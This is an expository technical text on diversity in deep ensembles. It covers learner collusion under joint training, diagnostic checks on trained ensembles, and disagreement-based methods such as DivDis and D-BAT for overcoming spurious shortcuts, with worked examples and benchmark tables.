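An average score also doesn't show where the disagreement occurs. Abe and colleagues trained ensembles with a term that encouraged diversity, then examined the test images on which members differed most. An ordinary deep ensemble classified most of these images correctly, so most of the added disagreement was on images that needed no correction. This proportion grew as they encouraged diversity more strongly.

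### How members can fake diversity

Members can also inflate diversity with offsets that cancel in the average. Suppose the target is 10 and two identical members both predict 11. Add 5 to the first and subtract 5 from the second:

| | Predictions | Mean | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11, 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After | 16, 6 | 11 | 26 | 25 | 1 |

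Average member error and diversity both rise by 25, and the ensemble's error stays the same. The two members now look very diverse, though they have learned the same things.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, argue that this happens when networks train on the ensemble's loss. For squared error, the ambiguity decomposition shows why it can. If members differ only by offsets that sum to zero, their diversity is the average squared offset. Negative correlation learning penalises this quantity with weight 1 − λ, so independent training (λ = 0) penalises it in full and joint training (λ = 1) does not penalise it at all. At λ = 0.9, the penalty is still a tenth of what it is in independent training, so offsets should become a serious problem only when λ is close to 1.

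The offsets can make the ensemble less accurate on new data if they vary with the input, because training makes them cancel only on the training examples. If the two offsets on a new input are +5.5 and −4.5, they shift the ensemble's prediction by 0.5. Constant offsets of +5 and −5 don't affect the ensemble's accuracy, because they cancel on every input.

Jeffares and colleagues also point to a loss of real diversity. If the members amount to one prediction split into several parts, averaging has few independent errors to remove. This is consistent with the overfitting that Reeve and Brown found as λ approached 1.

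### Joint and independent training compared

Jeffares and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same architecture and number of members on both sides, tuned the training settings, and judged every ensemble by its averaged probabilities. Independent training won in all eight comparisons, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points:

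| Network | Members | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (0.5×) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (1×) | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |

The direction of the result is convincing, but the size of the gap may not hold with longer training. Abe and colleagues reached 71.49% with only three independently trained ResNet-18s, so the networks in this comparison could probably have been trained to higher accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues stopped each run once its accuracy had not improved for 15 evaluations. In their tests on smaller images, joint training fit the training data more slowly, so early stopping may have put it at a disadvantage.

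They ran those tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training each ensemble for 100 passes through the data and repeating the experiment six times. The gap between test loss and training loss levelled off under independent training but grew much larger under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles also ended with a higher test loss. When they trained ensembles of five ResNets with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, accuracy was lowest at λ = 1. Ensembles of ten members and ensembles that averaged logits followed the same pattern. However, small convolutional networks had the lowest test loss at intermediate values of λ, so the results are not evidence against using a moderate λ.

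### Isolating the offsets

To test whether collusion was responsible, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression datasets: Bioconcentration, Weather, Facebook and Abalone. They varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated this ten times. They predicted that collusion would leave three signs.

The first was excessive diversity. On the test data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of λ and then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. A high ratio of diversity to ensemble error does not prove collusion, though. By the variance formula, 20 members with independent errors have a diversity 19 times their ensemble error, and that is the best case for averaging. The steep rise near λ = 1 is stronger evidence, because it matches what we would expect from the penalty on the offsets.

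The second sign was constant offsets. They computed the average difference between each member's predictions and the ensemble's over the dataset, then subtracted it from that member's predictions. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, and they proved that no other set of constants reduces diversity more. At λ = 1, the correction typically removed about half of the diversity. This is the most direct evidence for collusion, but the offsets cannot themselves explain the poor test accuracy, because they also cancel on new inputs.

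The third sign was dependence between members. Jeffares and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each model. The ensemble's error rose sharply when λ was near 1 and changed little elsewhere. For squared error, however, this result follows from the diversity already measured. If m of M members remain, the error rises on average by

diversity × (M − m) / [m(M − 1)]

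Removing six of ten members, for instance, raises the error by a sixth of the diversity. In regression, the removal test therefore measures how much accuracy a user would lose if members were missing, but it is not independent evidence of collusion.

The Facebook dataset was an exception, with test error hardly changing even when diversity became excessive. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that one feature held nearly all the predictive information, so there was no real diversity to lose. This fits the idea that the harm comes from losing useful differences rather than from the spread itself.

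### A failed remedy

Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members in each training batch, so that the member that would cancel another's offset was often absent. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s and λ = 1, diversity fell considerably, at least when they left out a large share of the members. But the members also became weaker, so the ensemble did not improve.

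They explain the failure by equating the method with bagging, which usually harms deep networks. The comparison seems too strong. Bagging withholds the same examples from a member throughout training, whereas a member that misses random batches will still see nearly every example over many passes. It does receive fewer updates, as few as 40% of the normal number, so longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

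### A case where joint training works

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the collusion explanation in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. They correctly point out that, at a fixed ensemble loss, any increase in diversity comes with an equal increase in average member error. Joint training therefore neither rewards nor penalises cancelling offsets.

The evidence comes from magnetic recordings of brain activity. One network processes many noisy recordings of a person hearing the same speech sound, and training applies the loss to the average of its logits. This method was best in six of seven settings. With groups of 100 recordings, it identified speech sounds with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 64.1%. Averaging the recordings before they entered the network gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the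 probabilities afterwards gave 11.3%. The network trained on averaged logits made more extreme predictions for single recordings than the one trained on single recordings, yet the average of its predictions worked well on new data. In the seventh setting, where the person imagined saying digits, averaging probabilities afterwards was better, at 52.6% compared with 41.8%.

The experiment shows that a loss on averaged outputs does not always lead to poor generalisation, but it is weaker evidence about separate networks. Here the same weights process every recording, and the order of the recordings is arbitrary, so the network can't add 5 to the first output and subtract 5 from the second. Any constant offset would apply to all the outputs and shift their average. The set-up therefore rules out the simplest form of collusion, which may partly explain why it works.

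People who train members independently can still use the ensemble's loss to decide when to stop training and how to adjust the confidence of the predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports clear benefits from doing so.

### What sequential training avoids

Training members one after another prevents earlier members from adjusting to later ones, because their weights are fixed. Suppose a finished member predicts 11 for a target of 10. A new member minimises its own squared error minus k times its squared distance from the first. With k = 0.5 it settles at 9, and the average is exactly right. With k = 0.8 it settles at 6, and the average of 8.5 is worse than the first member alone. In joint training, the first member could have hidden this problem by moving to 14, which would bring the average back to 10, but in sequential training the problem is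 visible in the ensemble's error.

A new member can still disagree by being wrong more often, as this example shows, or by learning a difference that is irrelevant to the task. Sequential training also doesn't always produce members that work on their own. In boosting, each new member learns to correct the existing members' errors, so it depends on them by design.

### Checks on a trained ensemble

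The following checks work best with a deep ensemble of the same networks, trained independently, as a reference.

1. Centre each member's outputs by subtracting its average difference from the ensemble on held-out data. If the ensemble averages logits, do this separately for each class. Diversity that disappears came from constant offsets. Offsets that vary with the input can survive, since a member that is 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the rest has an average offset of zero.
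2. Drop random members and measure the ensemble's loss again. Some increase is normal, so compare it with the increase in the reference ensemble. Also compare the members' average loss, because colluding members are individually much worse than independently trained ones.
3. Compute average member loss, ensemble loss and diversity on both training and held-out data. Large classifiers that train independently usually fit the training examples well and disagree mainly on new ones. If members do badly on training examples that the ensemble gets right, they probably depend on one another's errors. If average member loss rises more than diversity on the held-out data, the errors no longer cancel as well as they did in training.
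4. Swap a suspected feature, as Yunis did with the digits in MNIST-CIFAR, and count how many of each member's predictions change. If swapping the digits changes nearly all the predictions of both members, both rely on the digit, however much they disagree elsewhere. The test requires someone to suspect the right feature and to be able to change it without altering the rest of the input.

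## Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

The labelled images in MNIST-CIFAR do little to distinguish a model that uses the digit from one that uses the object, but unlabelled images can distinguish them. Given a picture of a zero above a truck, the first model predicts "car" and the second predicts "truck". Detecting this disagreement doesn't require a label for the picture.

Disagreement losses make use of such pictures. Every member learns the source labels in the usual way, and an extra term in the loss falls when members give different answers on unlabelled inputs, preferably from the target distribution. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the two best-known methods in the same form:

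total loss = sum of the members' source losses + α × average agreement between pairs of members on unlabelled data

The source losses keep each member among the functions that fit the labels, and the second term spreads the members out within that set.

### An early version for scarce labels

The idea is older than the work on shortcuts. Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*, wanted to make ordinary ensembles more accurate when labels are scarce. They imagined two pairs of classifiers, all perfect on the labelled data. A and B also agree on the unlabelled data, while C and D sometimes differ. They concluded that C and D make the better ensemble, which is reasonable if C and D are as accurate on new inputs as A and B. But wherever C and D differ, one of them must be wrong, while A and B might both be right.

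In their method, each member outputs a number between −1 and 1. The sign gives the class and the size gives the confidence. The disagreement loss is the product of two members' outputs, averaged over the unlabelled inputs and all pairs of members. The product is positive where the two members agree, negative where they disagree, and close to zero where either is unsure.

Zhang and Zhou tested this on 25 two-class datasets, using logistic regression for every member. They kept half of each dataset for testing and gave the members labels for only a quarter of the rest. With 20 members, the method was significantly more accurate than the same ensemble without a diversity term on 16 datasets and significantly less accurate on three. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, though accuracy on one breast cancer dataset rose by 12.7 points. Applying the diversity term to the labelled inputs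 instead gave significantly lower accuracy than the method on 14 datasets and higher accuracy on three. That comparison slightly favours the unlabelled data, because Zhang and Zhou produced the unlabelled-data ensemble by training the finished labelled-data ensemble further.

These experiments show that unlabelled data can improve an ensemble's average accuracy. But the labelled, unlabelled and test examples all came from the same distribution, so none of the experiments included a shortcut that stops working at test time.

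### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

Lee and colleagues designed Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) for underspecified data. Its first stage trains several heads that all fit the source labels. The second picks one of them, for instance by checking a few target labels.

The heads share one network except for its last layer, so an additional head costs very little. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs. It then adds up three terms:

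1. the cross-entropy of every head on the source batch
2. λ₁ times the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the target batch
3. λ₂ times a penalty on each head whose predicted classes occur in implausible proportions on the target batch.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies the two heads' class probabilities for each input and averages the products over the batch. This gives P(a, b), the estimated probability that the first head answers a and the second answers b. Averaging each head's probabilities separately gives P₁(a) and P₂(b). Then

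mutual information = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P₁(a) P₂(b))]

If the heads are independent, P(a, b) equals P₁(a) P₂(b), every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

Four target images are enough to show how this works. Write 0 for "car" and 1 for "truck", and suppose that every head is certain of its answers:

| Image | Digit reader | Object reader | Reversed digit reader |
|---|---|---|---|
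| Zero above car | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero above truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One above car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One above truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digit reader outputs 0011 and the object reader outputs 0101. Each of the four combinations of outputs occurs once, so P(a, b) is always ¼, which equals P(a)P(b) = ½ × ½. The mutual information between the outputs is therefore zero, the best possible score.

Two identical digit readers produce only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability ½. Their mutual information is ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2, or about 0.69. The digit reader and its reverse produce only (0, 1) and (1, 0), also with probability ½ each, so complete disagreement scores as badly as complete agreement, at 0.69.

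The reversed digit reader disagrees with the digit reader on every image, but its answers also depend only on the digit. One head's answer determines the other's, so the second head adds no information about the object. Lee and colleagues call such an opposite an "adversary", and they chose mutual information over plain disagreement to avoid rewarding it.

The independence term does not rule out a head that answers "truck" for all four images, because an answer that never changes is independent of every other head's. The third term in the loss penalises such a head by comparing the average of its predictions on the target batch with expected class proportions, usually those of the source labels. If the expected proportions are half and half, the penalty is 0.69 for the constant head and zero for the object reader. Neither term would penalise a head that gave both classes a probability of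 0.5 on every target image, but doing this on target images that resemble the source data would raise its source loss.

The penalty requires a guess about the target data, but the guess can apparently be rough. On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues varied the expected share of one class between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.1 still gave worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

They also tracked training on a toy problem with points in a square. One class of source points fills the upper left quarter and the other fills the lower right, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates them. The unlabelled points fill the whole square. For about the first 100 steps, the source loss fell while the two heads learned similar boundaries. After that, the mutual information fell as well, and the heads diverged until one depended on the horizontal position and the other on the vertical. When they trained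 20 heads restricted to straight boundaries, the heads covered the whole range of lines that fit the source data.

### D-BAT: one new member at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. Its members are separate networks. The first one trains on the source data in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second minimises its own source loss plus α times an agreement loss on unlabelled inputs. For two classes, the agreement loss on one input is

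−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first member gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the members would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the first member gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The probability that their answers differ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the probability that their answers differ is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the loss is about 1.71. If the first member gives it 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 whatever the second member predicts, so that input has no effect on the second member's training.

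For two classes, the expression in brackets equals (1 − f₁f₂)/2, where f₁ and f₂ are the members' outputs on Zhang and Zhou's scale from −1 to 1. The two losses therefore rank pairs of predictions on any given input in the same order. The logarithm makes the push towards disagreement stronger where both members confidently agree.

The following table compares D-BAT's loss with mutual information on the same four images. The first member answers 0011, and both members give each answer a probability of 0.9. Identical members have mutual information below 0.69 here because their answers no longer have a probability of 1.

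| Second member | Answers | Mutual information | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 0011 | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| Object reader | 0101 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Reversed digit reader | 1100 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

On its own, D-BAT's loss favours the reversed digit reader, but the source labels normally rule it out. To match those labels, the second member must answer "car" for a zero above a car and "truck" for a one above a truck, so it can only contradict the first member on the two mismatched images. Contradicting it on both gives 0101, the object reader.

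This protection fails if the second member can recognise which images come from the source data. It can then use the digit correctly on source images and reverse its answers on the others, without learning anything about objects. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not produce different features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. They also found that larger networks, which can more easily memorise the unlabelled images, needed a smaller α. DivDis penalises a full reversal, but a head that recognises target images could still avoid the penalty by following some independent and irrelevant rule, such as answering by brightness.

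When there are more than two classes, D-BAT reduces the problem to two by keeping the class to which the new member assigns the highest probability and grouping all the others together. It trains each additional member to minimise its average agreement with all the earlier ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the members simultaneously. This was sometimes unstable, and on a toy problem it produced two fairly complicated boundaries and missed the simplest one. They prefer to keep the simplest solution, since it could be the right one. DivDis trains its heads simultaneously. Each step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary training step because the network processes two batches, whereas D-BAT needs a complete training run for every member.

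### The link to discrepancy

D-BAT's loss comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on one distribution will do on another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced the discrepancy distance between two distributions in *Domain Adaptation*. *Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (2014) describes it as the largest gap, over all pairs of functions in the model class, between how much the two functions differ on the source data and how much they differ on the target data.

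Two functions that both fit the source labels perfectly do not differ on the source data at all, so for them the gap is just their disagreement on the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues consider only functions of this kind, and they assume that at least one of them is also right on the target data. The first member's target error is its disagreement with that correct function. Nobody knows which function is correct, but it can't disagree with the first member more than the most extreme candidate does:

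target error of the first member ≤ largest target disagreement between the first member and any function that fits the source data

Training the second member is an attempt to find that extreme candidate. A function that fits the source labels can disagree with the digit reader on at most two of the four images, so the bound is 50%. If the object is the intended feature, the digit reader's error rate is exactly 50%.

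The bound explains why disagreement between members is a useful warning about the first member, but it does not imply that the second is correct. Suppose the source label matches the digit, the object and the background colour, the target images contain all eight combinations equally often, and the first member uses only the digit. The second member that disagrees with it most will match it on the two combinations that occur in the source data and contradict it on the other six. If the object is the intended feature, this second member is right on only 75% of target images, because it contradicts the first member on two combinations where the first is right. A member that uses only the object would have zero mutual information with the first, so DivDis's loss is better suited to finding it here, although a member that uses only the colour would score equally well.

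Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple setting. Two binary features, such as colour and shape, both equal the label in the source data. The first member uses only colour, and the unlabelled data consist of the two combinations in which colour and shape differ. The source data fix the second member's answers when the features match, and the agreement loss is lowest when the second member contradicts the first on the mismatches. The only function that meets both requirements follows shape. The proof is correct but narrow in scope, since a member in this setting has just four possible inputs. A large network can contradict the first member in many other ways.

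The two teams disagree about which loss is right. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure". In their version of the square problem, plain disagreement selected the correct vertical boundary, while mutual information selected a diagonal one. But they took unlabelled points only from the two quarters with no source data. The vertical and horizontal boundaries give opposite answers everywhere in those quarters, so mutual information gives the correct pair the highest possible penalty. Lee and colleagues used points from all four quarters, where the two boundaries' predictions are independent. Each team's loss suits its own data, and Benoit and colleagues later confirmed that the better choice depends on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the hypotheses differ.

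Pagliardini and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a small batch gives a poor estimate of mutual information, which depends on the whole distribution of answers. D-BAT's loss is a sum over single inputs, so it works with batches of any size.

### DivDis where the shortcut predicts every label

The developers of both methods reported large gains in 2022 and 2023, especially with complete spurious correlations. As with Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues removed all the examples that contradicted the shortcut from CelebA (photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither). The target data still contained such examples, without labels. They trained two heads and used 16 target labels to pick one. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

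| Task | Shortcut | Single network | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive | smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI: relation of sentences | negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

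Group DRO gives extra weight to the subgroup with the highest loss, so it can do little when the source data contain no examples of the subgroup that matters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed for this setting. The wavy-hair task is an exception to DivDis's success, as even the single network did better.

When Lee and colleagues used target labels to pick the better member of the ordinary Waterbirds ensemble, its score rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage must come from how it trains the heads. The ensemble's 34.8% is surprisingly far above the single network's 7.0%, which makes the size of the gain less certain than its direction. Without the label-proportion penalty, DivDis scored 77.5%, so mutual information accounts for most of the improvement.

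On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the target images, while a single network, Group DRO and JTT stayed at chance. JTT trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the digit lets the first network classify every example correctly, there are no errors to give extra weight to. The other methods improved once some of the labelled images also broke the link between digit and object, and all the methods performed similarly when the source and target data had the same distribution.

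An accuracy of 75% is well below what a good object classifier can achieve. A head could also get 75% by classifying every matching image correctly and guessing on the mismatched ones. Better evidence comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. On randomly chosen source images, it highlighted the digit for one head and the object for the other, even though both heads gave the same answer.

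Lee and colleagues also tested whether DivDis can find more than two features. Each image was a square of four small pictures, from MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and all four predicted the source label. They then measured how well the best head could classify by each picture alone:

| | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
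| Two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every picture, but accuracy on the hardest feature stayed close to chance (50%), partly because each picture was only eight pixels wide, which limits even the upper bound. Two heads were enough to learn something about three of the four features, so heads do not correspond one-to-one with features.

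### DivDis on ordinary benchmarks

DivDis was no longer clearly ahead on the original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain a few labelled examples that contradict the shortcut. When developers could tune each method on worst-group accuracy, JTT scored 86.7% to DivDis's 85.6% on Waterbirds, and 81.1% to 55.0% on CelebA. This is probably because JTT gives more weight to the examples that contradict the shortcut, while DivDis's source loss treats them like any others.

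Tuning on worst-group accuracy requires someone to label which examples contradict the shortcut. When developers tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%. DivDis's CelebA result is therefore poor compared with what other methods can achieve using these labels, but better than what they achieved without them.

Camelyon17 tests how well models handle natural differences between hospitals. They must recognise tumours in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that is missing from the source data. Lee and colleagues used 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy. The best competitor, NoisyStudent, which trains new networks on an earlier network's predicted labels, reached 86.7%, and four other methods scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. All five competitors also used unlabelled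 target images, so access to those images cannot by itself explain DivDis's lead.

The gain on chest X-rays was smaller. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and slightly lowered it, from 0.904 to 0.902, for patients with a drain. One would expect this pattern if the chosen head relied less on the drain. But Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images so that half of them showed a drain, and a hospital could only do this if it already suspected the shortcut and knew which images showed a drain.

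### D-BAT's accuracy results

Pagliardini and colleagues used three datasets with a complete spurious correlation. In one, each digit had its own colour in the training images and random colours in the test images. The other two were MNIST-CIFAR and a version of it that replaced the car or truck with a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST. They also used Camelyon17, Office-Home and the original Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. Office-Home has 65 kinds of objects, and the networks trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on everyday photographs.

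They trained two members and reported the better one. In half of the experiments, the unlabelled data came from the target distribution. In the others, they used related images from elsewhere, such as digits that were not part of the task, frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks, or tissue from yet another hospital. The figures are overall test accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary, target data | D-BAT, target data | Ordinary, other data | D-BAT, other data |
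|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

(The coloured-digit task had ten classes in the first set-up and five in the second, which is why the ordinary network's accuracy differs.)

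The gains are very large where a shortcut predicts every label and the intended feature is fairly easy to learn. They are smaller on the harder car and truck pictures, particularly when the unlabelled data contain no cars or trucks. On Office-Home, which has no planted shortcut, the difference is within the variation between runs.

Selecting the better member also required labelled data with information that the source data lacked. In the coloured and stacked datasets, the validation images used for this choice had random shortcuts, so someone with only source labels could not have made the same choice. The validation labels do not explain the gains, however, because an ordinary network never learned the second feature.

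The Camelyon17 result is harder to interpret. The best α was only 10⁻⁶. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the images from different hospitals are quite similar, so stronger disagreement would force the second member into errors. With two classes, the gradient of the agreement loss with respect to the difference between a member's logits is at most 1, so after multiplication by α it is at most 10⁻⁶ for any input. This alone seems unlikely to add 12.8 points. The second member also processes images from the new hospital during training, which may adapt the layers that normalise its internal values even without the agreement loss. A run with the same unlabelled images and α = 0 would separate the two effects.

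Averaging the two members was less accurate than using the better one on Waterbirds (87.5% compared with 88.7%) and Camelyon17 (91.9% compared with 93.1%), but more accurate on Office-Home (52.7% compared with 51.1%). These results fit the earlier example of averaging a digit reader with an object reader. Averaging helps as usual when neither member relies on a bad shortcut.

### D-BAT's uncertainty results

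If one member gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, so training members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs should also make the ensemble less confident there. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with networks that learned to distinguish zeros from ones. They blended an image of a zero with an image of a one, and also extended the blend past either digit to produce images unlike anything in the training data. The unlabelled images, on which D-BAT trains members to disagree, were of the digits two to nine. Over 20 repetitions, ensembles of two ordinary networks were uncertain only near the halfway point between the digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the images beyond the two digits. Both kinds of ensemble classified about 99% of normal test images correctly. The degree of uncertainty varied a lot from run to run, since members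 can disagree in many ways.

In a second test, ensembles of four networks learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and were then tested on pictures from CIFAR-100. A deep ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, although none of the five classes was correct. So did MC-dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. D-BAT usually gave its chosen class a probability below 0.7. It was 91.2% accurate on the five classes it had learned, compared with 92% for the deep ensemble and 90.4% for MC-dropout.

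D-BAT had an advantage in this comparison because its unlabelled data were the other five CIFAR-10 classes. These are small photographs of unfamiliar objects, much like the CIFAR-100 pictures in the test, and the other two methods had no access to them. The result shows that disagreement training can use examples of unfamiliar inputs to lower confidence on similar ones, while reducing accuracy by less than one point. To tell whether disagreement is a particularly good way to use the unlabelled pictures, we would need to compare it with other methods that train on them.

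## Choosing the unlabelled data and the amount of disagreement

Disagreement losses reward ensemble members for making different predictions on unlabelled inputs, but how much the members should differ depends on those inputs. If few of the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR pictures show a digit and an object from different classes, a member that classifies by the digit and one that classifies by the object should agree on most of them. A loss that makes these two members disagree more often than that rewards mistakes.

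The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which the competing hypotheses differ. In MNIST-CIFAR, this is the share of mismatched pictures. Benoit and colleagues instead use the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature agree, so a spurious ratio of 0 is a mix rate of 1.

### The mix rate that each loss assumes

The following table gives the DivDis and D-BAT losses for the correct pair (a digit reader and an object reader) at different mix rates. Both classes are equally common, and each member gives its answer a probability of 0.9.

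| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | Agreement loss (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The correct pair has the lowest possible mutual information at a mix rate of 0.5 and, for members this confident, the lowest possible agreement loss at a mix rate of 1. On each measure, some incorrect pair scores better at any other mix rate. Suppose 25 of 100 pictures are mismatched. The object reader can lower the mutual information to zero by switching to wrong answers on 25 of the matched pictures, divided evenly between the classes, and it can lower the agreement loss by doing so on all 75. Training on the source labels discourages these changes, because matched pictures look like source pictures, so the outcome depends on the balance between the source-label loss and the disagreement term.

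DivDis assumes 0.5 only when the classes are balanced. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, show that two hypotheses have zero mutual information exactly when the mix rate equals

P₁(0) × P₂(1) + P₁(1) × P₂(0)

where P₁(0) is the share of inputs that the first hypothesis puts in class 0, and so on. In one of their versions of CelebA, the two hypotheses put 92% and 20% of the photographs in class 0, so the formula gives 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20, or about 0.75. With classes this uneven, DivDis suits data on which the hypotheses differ three quarters of the time.

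### A worked example in two dimensions

Benoit and colleagues analysed the square problem, where the source points fill only the upper left and lower right quarters. They assumed that the true boundary is vertical, that the first member has learned the horizontal one, and that every member is a straight line through the centre. To compare the losses alone, they also trained DivDis's members one after another, as D-BAT does.

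When the unlabelled points lie only in the other two quarters, as in Pagliardini and colleagues' version, the mix rate is 1 and D-BAT finds the true boundary. Swapping the classes of the horizontal boundary would also make it disagree with the first member everywhere, but it would not fit the source labels. DivDis finds the diagonal from lower left to upper right, which fits the source labels and agrees with the first member on half of the unlabelled points.

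When the unlabelled points fill the whole square evenly, as in Lee and colleagues' version, the mix rate is 0.5 and DivDis finds the true boundary. D-BAT still trains for disagreement everywhere, but only the swapped horizontal boundary provides it, and that boundary gets every source label wrong.

Between these cases, DivDis's line turns gradually. To reach 50% agreement, the second member has to agree with the shortcut on some points where the shortcut is wrong, so its error rate on the unlabelled points is the mix rate minus 0.5:

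| Mix rate | DivDis's boundary | Errors on unlabelled points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | vertical | 0% |
| 0.75 | 34° from vertical | 25% |
| 1 | 45° from vertical | 50% |

The results matched the theory in tests with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, and in tests with a small neural network instead of straight lines. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT's network misclassified some of its training data.

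The proof assumes that members are always completely certain. Any agreement then makes D-BAT's logarithm infinite, so the source labels have no influence, however small the weight α of the agreement loss. With less certain predictions they do have some. Let m be the mix rate, and suppose that the first member is certain while the second gives the correct label a probability p on inputs that resemble the source data. The part of the second member's loss that depends on p is

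−log p − α(1 − m) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/[1 + α(1 − m)]. At a mix rate of 0.5, p is 0.95 for α = 0.1 and 0.29 for α = 5, so a flexible network should misclassify these inputs only with the larger α. This suggests that a small α could make D-BAT usable at lower mix rates.

### Accuracy at different mix rates

Benoit and colleagues tested this by training LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST-CIFAR and on the version with clothing in place of vehicles. They varied how often digit and object matched in the unlabelled pictures. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. As the mix rate approached zero, every method's accuracy fell to chance, because the unlabelled pictures then contain no more information about the object than the labelled ones.

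Adjusting α did not solve the problem. Even with the best α for each mix rate, chosen using labelled validation images, the accuracy curves kept the same shape. Larger values generally worked better. A small α protects the fit to the source labels, but it is probably too small to make the network learn the harder feature.

On CelebA the effect was much weaker. The target was hair colour, the shortcut was gender, and the two matched in all the labelled photographs. Average test accuracies in per cent were:

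| Mix rate of unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
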